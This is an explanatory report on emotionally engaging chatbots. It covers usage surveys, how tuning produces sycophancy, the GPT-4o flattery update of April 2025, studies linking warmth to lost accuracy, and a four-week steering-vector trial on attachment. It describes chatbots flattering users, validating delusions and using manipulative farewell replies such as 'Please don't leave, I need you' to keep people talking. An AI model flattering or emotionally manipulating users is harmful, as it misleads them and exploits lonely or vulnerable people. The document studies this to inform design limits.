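# Limits on emotionally engaging chatbot behaviour: the evidence of harm, the design measures and whether they can be undone

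## What are emotionally engaging chatbots, and what would it mean to limit them?

Emotionally engaging chatbots are conversational programs whose replies express affection, concern or personal interest, and which many people treat partly as a friend, partner or counsellor. Some, such as Replika and Character.AI, are companionship apps. Others are assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which people use mostly for search, schoolwork and office tasks and sometimes for comfort. Supporters value them as company for lonely people and as a place to talk without fear of judgement. Critics point to users who find it hard to stop using them or who withdraw from friends, and to several suicides that followed long exchanges with a chatbot. Sixteen US states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's commission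 on technology and science (JCOTS).

Much of the argument concerns design limits, which restrict how a chatbot behaves or how the product works. One such limit might forbid a chatbot from claiming to have feelings, and another might turn off its memory of past conversations. Design limits differ from bans on subject matter, such as a rule against giving instructions for self-harm.

In this invented example of emotionally engaging behaviour, Dana opens a chat app one evening and types hello. The chatbot replies, "I missed you today. I kept thinking about what you told me last night, about your sister. Hardly anyone sees their family as clearly as you do." A few minutes later, Dana types that it is time for bed, and the chatbot replies, "Already? Please stay a little. There is something I have wanted to tell you."

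"I missed you" is emotional expression, a statement about the chatbot itself. It is literally false for a typical chatbot, because the language model does no computing for Dana between sending a reply and receiving the next message. The compliment on how clearly Dana sees things is flattery, a form of what researchers call sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. The mention of the sister is personal memory and may be accurate. The plea to stay is pressure on a decision that Dana has already made.

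Any of these can occur without the others. An assistant can remember a user's nut allergy when suggesting a recipe without being warm. A counter that resets when the user skips a day creates pressure to return without any emotional language. Two broader terms group such features by what they do. Relationship-seeking behaviour is output that builds a bond. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, include humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal investment in the user. Engagement-maximising behaviour is output, or a product feature, that makes sessions longer or more frequent whether or not the user benefits. A chatbot that warmly wishes a user good night and lets the session end would be relationship-seeking but not engagement-maximising.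 In practice, the features can be linked. When Kirk and colleagues increased relationship-seeking behaviour in a model, its sycophancy also rose.

How human a chatbot seems also depends on the user. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguish anthropomorphic design, the human-like cues that a developer builds in, from anthropomorphism, the user's perception of a mind in the result. Users of Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot ELIZA credited a very simple program with understanding, a tendency now called the "ELIZA effect". A design limit can remove cues such as a human name or a claim to feel lonely, but the chatbot's language will still be fluent. Freire and colleagues argue that fluent language alone strongly invites people to perceive a mind, even when they know that they are talking to a computer.

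### Companion and general-purpose chatbots

A companion chatbot is designed or marketed to sustain a social or emotional relationship with its user. *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, adds that users can customise such companions. A general-purpose chatbot is an assistant for many tasks, but people may also use it for company or emotional support.

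Both definitions depend on what the maker intends, but people also use chatbots in ways the maker did not intend. JCOTS cites a 2025 survey of British 13-to-17-year-olds in which 79% had used an AI companion, and the one they preferred was ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. It also describes a six-month study in which participants often began with a task and drifted into intimate conversation. The large developers also blur the distinction by now training their assistants to have an appealing character. Anthropic, for instance, writes of a "warm relationship" between users and its assistant Claude, but does not want users to mistake the relationship for more than it is.

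Whether a chatbot is labelled general-purpose or companion seems to give some indication of its risk, even though the label is a poor guide to where emotional use takes place. JCOTS concludes that the distinction has no meaning for policy, but its own evidence does not quite support that. In one study it cites, general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately to adolescents in a mental health emergency more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots.

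### How common emotional use is

The best-known British figures come from a survey that Kirk and colleagues gave to 2,028 adults in spring 2025, before a month-long trial. A third (33%) had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous twelve months; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Among people with any such use, 68% had used a general-purpose system for it and 5% a dedicated companion. They could name several products, and the two shares exclude everyone else in the survey, according to a chart note in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* by the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that took part in the research. Dedicated companions therefore reached about 2% of the whole sample. The sample matched the census on age, gender and race, but its members had signed up through an online panel for a study of conversations with AI, so they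 may have been readier than most people to talk to one.

A later British figure is almost the same, but it covers regular users of language models rather than all adults. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports that in December 2025, 31% of these users turned to the models for personal and emotional support, which included help with decisions. American adults report less such use. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that one in ten ever use chatbots for emotional support. The share is twice that among adults under 30, according to the title of Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

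For American teenagers the estimates diverge widely:

- McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, found that 12% of 13-to-17-year-olds had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. The survey took place in autumn 2025.
- Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey from March 2026, put the share who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI at 39% of AI users aged 13 to 15 and 48% of those aged 16 and 17.
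- The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

Some of the spread may be real growth, but more of it probably comes from differences in the questions asked. One 15-year-old told NPR that before a chemistry test he repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether his grade average would survive. He was turning to a chatbot under stress, but he might not call that emotional support. Frequency also matters. In the Common Sense Media survey, only 13% of AI users aged 9 to 17 discussed their feelings with AI at least weekly, and just 5% of all those surveyed would take a personal problem to a chatbot before a person.

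### How developers build a chatbot

Nearly all of these products run on a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next. The developer first trains the model on a vast amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. At that stage, the model can continue almost any text in a fitting style. The developer then tunes it, often by having people compare alternative answers to the same message and mark the one they prefer, then adjusting the model to make similar answers more likely. Kirk and colleagues point out that these preferences usually concern brief, isolated exchanges, whereas people use the finished product for months.

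A chatbot adds two layers to the tuned model: standing instructions and the surrounding app. The model receives the instructions as text before each conversation, and they can set a tone or a persona. The app includes notifications, counters and stored conversations. Personal memory is commonly part of the app. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, for example, software summarised each participant's earlier conversations and added the summary to the model's instructions. An operator can switch off this kind of memory without changing the model, while a lasting change in the model's manner may need new tuning.

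### Five kinds of limit

Proposals to limit emotionally engaging chatbots fall into five kinds, according to what they govern.

| What the limit governs | Typical rules | What would change for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot may say about itself | No claims of feelings or of a human life; reminders that it is a program | No "I missed you" |
| How it may treat the user | No unearned praise; no guilt or teasing when the user wants to leave | No compliment, and a plain good night |
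| What it may remember | Memory off unless the user turns it on; a right to see and delete what the company stores | No mention of the sister without Dana's prior choice |
| How long or how often people may use it | Break reminders, daily caps, no rewards for unbroken daily use | Perhaps a notice after an hour |
| Who may use it | Minimum ages, or a restricted version for minors | A check of Dana's age |

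These categories overlap in places. For example, "There is something I have wanted to tell you" makes a claim about the chatbot and also encourages the user to keep talking. Rules about how a chatbot treats users are the hardest to word, because the same behaviour can help users or keep them in the conversation. JCOTS gives the example of follow-up questions, which can teach people to use a system well but can also draw them into very long conversations.

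Some proposals about memory place more limits on the company than on the chatbot's conversations. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who came to over-rely on companion chatbots, recommends that products let users control what the system remembers, let them take their data elsewhere, and give them technical and emotional support for leaving.

Limits on who may use a chatbot depend on age assurance, which means checking or estimating whether a user is a minor. Methods range from asking users for their birthdate, to estimating age from their behaviour, to checking an identity document. The weakest methods do little to keep children out. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, yet 36% of American 9-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used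 an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

### Heavy use, attachment, dependence and harm

Which kind of limit makes sense depends on what is going wrong, and surveys and headlines use the terms for these problems loosely. Heavy use is a quantity, such as hours per day or sessions per week. Attachment is a bond, which researchers often measure by separation distress, meaning sadness when a conversation ends or when the user loses access to a chatbot. Emotional dependence is persistent or growing reliance on a chatbot for emotional needs, even though that reliance brings little benefit or displaces other support. Harm means that a person ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been, for example through deeper depression, lost friendships or suicide. JCOTS lists dependency as a harm in its own right. That is defensible if loss of control is bad in itself, but it makes dependency harmful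 by definition, when evidence could show whether it leaves people worse off.

People can use a product often without caring much about it. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports that 47% of American teenagers use AI in their free time at least weekly, but only 11% of teenage users enjoy it "a lot". In its survey, 4% of 9-to-17-year-olds chose ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without. Many of them may think of ChatGPT much as they think of a search engine.

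Measures of "dependency" can mix practical with emotional reliance. Common Sense Media counted young AI users as showing signs of dependency if they said that a month without AI would be hard, that homework is difficult without it, or that AI sometimes seems to understand them better than most people do. By this measure, 29% of young AI users showed signs of dependency, including 52% of those who used AI daily. Only the last criterion directly concerns emotion, and 11% of young AI users agreed with it.

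The same gap appears among young adults. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) used separate scales for problematic use, emotional dependence, and addiction, and compared participants who were dependent on AI with those who were not. Some statements did not separate the groups, including one about feeling an unbearable emptiness when a chatbot becomes distant and one about chatbots having damaged the participant's relationships. The median answer to both statements was 1, the bottom of the scale, in both groups, so a typical dependent participant reported neither problem.

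Attachment need not lead to dependence. Kirk and colleagues note that attachment also deepens in healthy human relationships after the initial excitement fades. They therefore separately measured how much participants liked the chatbot, how sad they felt when the week's conversations ended, whether they wanted AI companionship in future, and how they scored on standard scales of depression, anxiety, loneliness and wellbeing. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of relational risks in AI companionship, also codes attachment, dependency and negative emotions separately. Where its participants described emotional dependence on AI, they also described negative emotions ten times and attachment five times. The chatbot does not always cause the distress. One participant was sad to be confiding in an AI because they had no one else. Dependence may also have causes outside the user's psychology.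 *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* argues that a company's control over the product can turn emotional attachment into technical and economic dependence.

Most surveys lack the comparison needed to show that chatbots cause harm. In the JED Foundation's data, students who used AI when in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. The suicidal thoughts may well have begun before a student first used a chatbot. Kayla Anderson, who leads the foundation's research, told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI use contributes to the distress or distressed students turn to AI. The psychologist Anne Maheux said that preliminary data from other researchers suggest that both happen. Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who use AI daily feel lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those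 who use it less than monthly or never, but lonely children may simply use it more.

Harm can also occur without heavy use, attachment or dependence. For example, a user in crisis might open a chatbot for the first time and receive a reply that encourages self-harm. A daily time cap would not help that user, but it might help someone who talks to a chatbot until three in the morning, whether or not they feel any affection for it.

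## How do chatbots come to act this way, and does it keep people talking?

A chatbot's warm or flattering manner can come from the text it was trained on, from the ratings developers use to tune it, or from the persona and features a company adds afterwards. Researchers have tested some of these causes directly. Revenue's role is harder to establish because companies publish little about why they release one version of a chatbot over another.

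### What ratings reward

Chatbots may pick up some of this manner from human writing. People often soften hard truths to protect a relationship, and Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) suggest in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that a model that imitates warm writing may also learn to avoid contradicting people. This is a hypothesis, and they did not trace the habit to particular texts.

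The evidence about ratings is firmer. According to the review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), people who compare alternative answers during tuning often prefer the one that matches their stated view, and optimising for such preferences can make a model less truthful. The same preference appears when people choose a chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 participants talk briefly with three unlabelled chatbots. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. All three chatbots had the same instructions about tone, so friendliness alone should not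 explain the result.

Many rounds of tuning can then turn a modest preference into a model that flatters nearly everyone, including the 45% who preferred one of the other chatbots. A compliment may improve a single answer, but the person who rated that answer had not spent a month reading compliments in every reply.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

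The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal, a score used in tuning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI called this an early assessment and described no experiment that removed one change at a time. User feedback therefore very probably contributed, but how much is unknown.

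The warning signs before the release were weak compared with the favourable test results. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and so did its A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), four employees said that users in the A/B test were also more likely to come back to this version daily.

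OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a discussion channel about that problem.

OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions late on the Sunday night, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included the restored version. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default that August and later retired it.

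### Whether warmth itself costs accuracy

The April update changed several things at once, so it cannot show what warmth does on its own. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to change only the style. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies more warmly, and tuned five models on the result. The instructions to GPT-4o, printed in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to use caring language, validate the user's feelings, write informally like a trusted friend and keep every factual detail the same.

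The researchers then asked the original and the warmer models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warmer models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is higher than the average for any of the four tests, and probably describes particular models under the worst conditions. The gap depended on what else the user wrote:

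- It was 11.9 points when the message expressed sadness.
- It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France.
- It narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

Tuning of any kind can damage a model, so the team also tuned three of the five models on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception among the smallest models, so a developer relying on such tests could miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than tuning it.

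Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is the root cause of the lost accuracy. They built a larger set of conversations from the same source and, unlike the earlier study, also tuned a model on the unaltered replies. That model lost about as much accuracy as the warm model, or more. One Llama model's score on the misconceptions test fell by 9 points with or without the warm rewriting. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to a mismatch between the long, rambling chats used for tuning and the short factual questions used for testing.

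Their objection is strong for small models, the only kind they tuned, but it does not explain why cold tuning did so little damage to larger models, including GPT-4o, in the earlier study. Their own results also suggest that warmth has some effect. When they tuned models on material closer to the tests, a uniformly warm tone led to scores for honesty under pressure that were 7 to 29 points lower, across three models, than a tone adapted to the subject. Their sycophancy test provides little evidence either way, because the models gave the sycophantic answer more than 90% of the time before any tuning. Together, the two studies suggest that warmth can reduce accuracy, but that careless tuning causes part of the loss measured in small models.

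### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments were out of date by late 2026. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A simulated user sent each model five messages, adapting to its replies while insisting, pleading or citing personal experience. In one scenario, a user anxious about a performance review presses for help justifying manipulated test data. The researchers separately scored whether the model gave way without good reason and whether it acknowledged the user's feelings accurately and respectfully.

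The models often gave in to users and were rarely cold. Instructing them to put accuracy first made them less sycophantic but more dismissive. The researchers made the scenarios hard on purpose. They wrote two versions of each and, if a DeepSeek model had failed one, kept that version, so the failure rates probably overstate how often models give in during ordinary use. Even so, the newer models still had the problem.

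GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. But Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking behaviour increased over a longer period across 100 models.

### Personas, memory and revenue

A persona in a chatbot's standing instructions affects its honesty differently depending on the model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared agreeable and disagreeable personas in 13 fairly small models and found that the agreeable personas were more sycophantic in many of the models. In some models, though, an explicit persona led to less sycophancy than a generic instruction did. Memory can make a persona feel like an acquaintance, and notifications and rewards for daily use give people reasons to return.

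There is some evidence that companies add these features to keep people talking longer. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, as one that its developers explicitly optimised for engagement. The paper also lists commercial incentives and short design cycles as likely causes of harmful behaviour, but presents these links as hypotheses that still need testing.

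By April 2025, the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company tracks whether people return because that shows the product is useful. It may well show that, but a return rate does not distinguish people who come back because they got help from those who find it hard to stay away.

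The incentive also depends on how a company earns money. An app that shows advertisements can earn more from every extra minute. An app that charges a flat subscription earns the same however long each session lasts and pays for the additional computing, so it gains mainly when people renew. On that reasoning, apps with advertisements would try hardest to prolong conversations.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

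In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) looked for attempts to keep people talking at the end of conversations. If a person says goodbye, the chatbot can respond before they leave, which it can't do if they silently close the app. The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. In three collections of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest.

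The researchers then collected 200 chatbot replies to farewells from each of six popular commercial apps. GPT-4o played the user, although the abstract describes these as "real farewells". It exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot, and then the researchers sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the authors judged whether each reply used emotional manipulation to delay the exit, and they agreed almost every time.

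| App | Advertisements | Paid extras | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59.0% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57.0% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

The widely quoted average of 37% leaves out Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a social purpose as well as profit. Its result shows that a companion chatbot can let people leave without clinging replies, so the technology does not make such replies unavoidable.

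The comparison is weaker evidence that revenue causes the behaviour. Flourish differs from the other apps in its purpose as well as its income, and Chai, which carried advertisements, had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. The characters may also matter. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random. Users create the characters on Character.ai, so a possessive reply could come from a character that someone wrote to be possessive. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from optimisation, comes from developers' instructions or is a side effect of tuning.

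### Curiosity, anger and the extra messages

To test whether the tactics work, the same team had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell, and the chatbot replied with either a plain goodbye or a message using one of five tactics taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

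| Reply to the farewell | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
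| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |

(A sixth tactic, ignoring the farewell, made up 3% of the manipulative replies, and the experiment did not include it.)

All five tactics kept people talking longer than a plain goodbye did. The most effective was hinting at something still unsaid, as the chatbot did in its last line to Dana. This tactic produced the headline figure of up to 14 times more messages, which is so large partly because people who got a plain goodbye sent almost none. In absolute terms, the hint added between three and four messages and kept people talking for less than a minute and a half longer.

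Curiosity best explains why people kept talking after the hint. The researchers read 50 of these continued conversations, and in every one the participant wanted to know what the chatbot had to say. Anger was associated with more messages and more words but not more time, which fits short protests such as "Are you threatening me?" Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the extra engagement. In the continued conversations the researchers read across all the tactics, three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% stayed polite.

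The researchers could randomly assign the replies but not people's feelings, so their evidence about curiosity and anger is correlational. A second experiment, with 1,160 Americans, supports the curiosity explanation. The hint made people more curious than a plain goodbye did, though both groups expected to enjoy continuing about equally. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it does not seem to depend on an established bond.

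In both experiments, people said goodbye because the study told them to, at the end of a compulsory session, so probably few had a pressing reason to leave, such as needing to sleep. The results also cover only the few minutes after the goodbye. They do not show whether someone who gets these replies every night uses the app more over a month, or gets annoyed and deletes it.

In a final experiment, another 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated, on a 100-point scale, how inclined they would be to stop using such an app. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 43 after the hint of something unsaid, 70 after emotional neglect and 74 after restraint. Fear of losing customers may therefore discourage companies from the cruder tactics, but it gives them little reason to drop the hint, which keeps people talking longest.

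## What do randomised trials show about harm and benefit?

In randomised trials, researchers have found that a chatbot's manner changes how people feel about the chatbot and, to a small extent, about the people around them. Over a few weeks, they have found little change in mental health. Researchers in these trials assign people to groups by chance, so the groups start out alike on average and a later difference between them probably comes from the treatment. The farewell experiments measured a few extra minutes of conversation, but finding out whether a warm chatbot leaves people better or worse off takes weeks and a comparison group.

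### One chatbot at five strengths

The trial by Kirk and colleagues is the most informative because they varied one model's manner in measured steps. They used a steering vector, which is a direction in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They trained the vector on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They then multiplied the vector by a strength, λ, and added the result to the activations at one layer of the model. A positive λ makes the model warm and talkative about itself, and a negative λ makes it cold and formal. The trial used five values of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1) in Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download and alter.

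Written instructions can produce similar personas, but users can override the instructions by asking for a different manner. When simulated users did this partway through a conversation, models that relied on instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points. The unsteered model (λ = 0) also changed its manner easily on request, so the main analysis excludes it and compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones.

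Sycophancy rose with warmth, from a test score of 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. People with a warm model therefore probably also received more flattery, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the two.

Of the 2,028 British adults who signed up, 1,996 began the conversations, which lasted five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned the model's strength, whether it remembered earlier conversations, and whether the topics were emotional (health, careers, relationships) or debates about UK policy. More than 90% reached the final session, and dropout rates were similar across versions. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and, about a month later, answered follow-up questions. People were not randomly assigned to the four-week or single-session study, so comparisons between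 the two are weaker evidence than comparisons within either.

| Outcome after or during four weeks | Warm models minus cold models |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Relying on it for problems or advice | +2.7 |
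| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Mood straight after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (no clear difference) |

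All but the last two rows use 100-point scales. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average.

### Less liking, more attachment

These averages cover a month in which people tired of the warm models and slowly took to the cold ones. They found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings from a single sitting therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy warmth a month later.

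Attachment moved in the other direction. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week across all groups, and a little faster with the warm models. Feeling understood fell by 1.7 points a week. Kirk and colleagues interpret this using addiction research, which distinguishes liking an experience (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to repeat it). The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

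Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access for good. It may therefore reflect mild sadness about the end of a pleasant four-week routine rather than attachment that grew steadily throughout.

To avoid relying only on self-report, the researchers also told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them either finish at once or spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye. 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single session. Goodbye rates did not differ clearly between warm and cold models, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one.

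Interest in future companionship also grew with repeated exposure. Four weeks with a warm model raised it by 5.8 points compared with a cold one, and four weeks of emotional topics raised it by 7.5 points compared with political topics. A single session had no clear effect a month later. The trial measured stated intentions and did not track who later used a companion app.

### Why the middle of the range matters most

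Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked when the chatbot's warmth was set to λ = 0.5, and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. People may be put off when a machine displays a lot of emotion or claims lived experience.

The researchers fitted the curve with an equation of the form a + bλ + cλ² + dλ³. For most of these outcomes, b was positive, while c and d were negative. Near zero, the bλ term dominates and the score rises with warmth. As λ grows, the squared and cubed terms grow faster and pull the score down again. With invented values of 8, −2 and −4 for b, c and d, the five tested settings would score −6, −4, 0, +3 and +2 relative to the unsteered model. The highest-scoring of these settings is 0.5, but the invented curve peaks at about 0.67, between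 two tested settings. The true peak in the trial may likewise lie somewhat to either side of 0.5.

Because of this shape, a rule that softened an extreme persona from λ = 1 to λ = 0.5 could increase attachment, since it would remove the behaviour that puts people off and keep the behaviour that draws them in. Lowering λ to zero or below should reduce attachment. But these predictions come from comparing different people at different strengths. No participant's chatbot changed during the trial, and someone who has chosen an extravagantly affectionate companion may react differently from a panel member who was randomly assigned one.

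Ordinary products seem to fall on the rising part of the curve. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test messages to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 matched a λ of about 0.28, which is closer to the peak at 0.5 than to any other strength in the trial. Making such a model somewhat warmer would probably increase attachment, and making it cooler would reduce it. Because the scores come from a model's ratings of single replies, they show the trend more reliably than the exact position, and they do not cover models released in 2026.

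Among people who said goodbye to the model at its coldest setting (λ = −1), 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings. About 400 people had that model and fewer than half of all participants said goodbye, so the 15.8% probably represents no more than 30 people. The question was also about their feelings towards the chatbot, which is narrower than distress. Still, the result suggests that a limit could go too far, and that a chatbot that refuses all warmth at a goodbye can hurt someone who has talked to it for a month.

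### How many people does a warm chatbot push towards dependence?

Kirk and colleagues also looked at participants individually, because some people may react much more strongly than the average. They estimated two trends for each participant, one in how likeable and engaging the chatbot seemed and one in sadness when the week's conversations ended. They classed the 23.0% whose liking fell while their sadness rose as showing signs of dependency. Another 45.2% increased on both measures, 18.1% decreased on both, and 13.8% liked the chatbot more without growing sadder when the conversations ended.

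The profile was more common with warm models, with an odds ratio of 1.28. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. Kirk and colleagues converted this ratio into a number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed for one more of them to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)

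Calculating the number needed to harm requires the risk in the comparison group as well as the odds ratio. The published figures imply that this risk was about 21%, which is odds of 0.266 (0.21 ÷ 0.79). Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.28 gives odds of 0.340, or a risk of about 25.4%. The difference is 4.4 percentage points, so roughly one more person fitted the profile for every 23 (1 ÷ 0.044) who had a warm model instead of a cold one. With the same odds ratio and a starting risk of only 2%, the number needed to harm would be above 180.

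The effect was larger when the researchers combined warmth with emotional topics, which is closer to how people use companion apps. The odds ratio was 1.70 compared with cold models discussing politics. Risks of about 18% in the comparison group and 27% in the companionship group are consistent with the published result, and the 9-point difference gives a number needed to harm of 11.

The statistical evidence is fairly strong for the combined effect but borderline for warmth alone. For warmth, the researchers tested only for an increase and obtained a p-value of 0.025, meaning that if warmth made no difference, chance would produce an increase at least this large about one time in 40. Testing for a change in either direction would give a p-value of about 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

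The profile's definition matters more than its exact frequency. The classification depends on the direction of two trends and does not require lost sleep, failed attempts to stop or neglected friends. If Dana's liking for a chatbot fell from 80 to 78 over the month while sadness at the end of the week rose from 20 to 24, Dana would fit the profile, even though neither change need affect daily life. About 18% of people who debated policy with a cold, formal chatbot also fitted it, and few clinicians would call all of them dependent. The profile is best understood as an early sign that might precede dependence in some people, though nobody has yet shown how often it does.

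Psychologists disagree about whether people's bonds with chatbots count as attachment. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The review concluded that people form meaningful bonds with them, but that the studies do not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that people do form attachments to AI companions. He cites the four established markers of an attachment relationship: users seek closeness to companions, grieve when they lose them, turn to them for comfort, and may draw confidence from them in the rest of life. He concedes that the evidence for the last is the weakest. Even on his account, attachment can be beneficial, so settling the dispute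 would not show that companions harm people.

### Mood, mental health and beliefs

Warm models made people feel slightly better straight after a conversation, but this advantage faded over the month. Kirk and colleagues also combined their questionnaires into one score for emotional health and another for social health, and the advantage did not carry over to either. The estimated effect of warmth on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. The trial was large enough that this result makes even a modest average benefit or harm unlikely.

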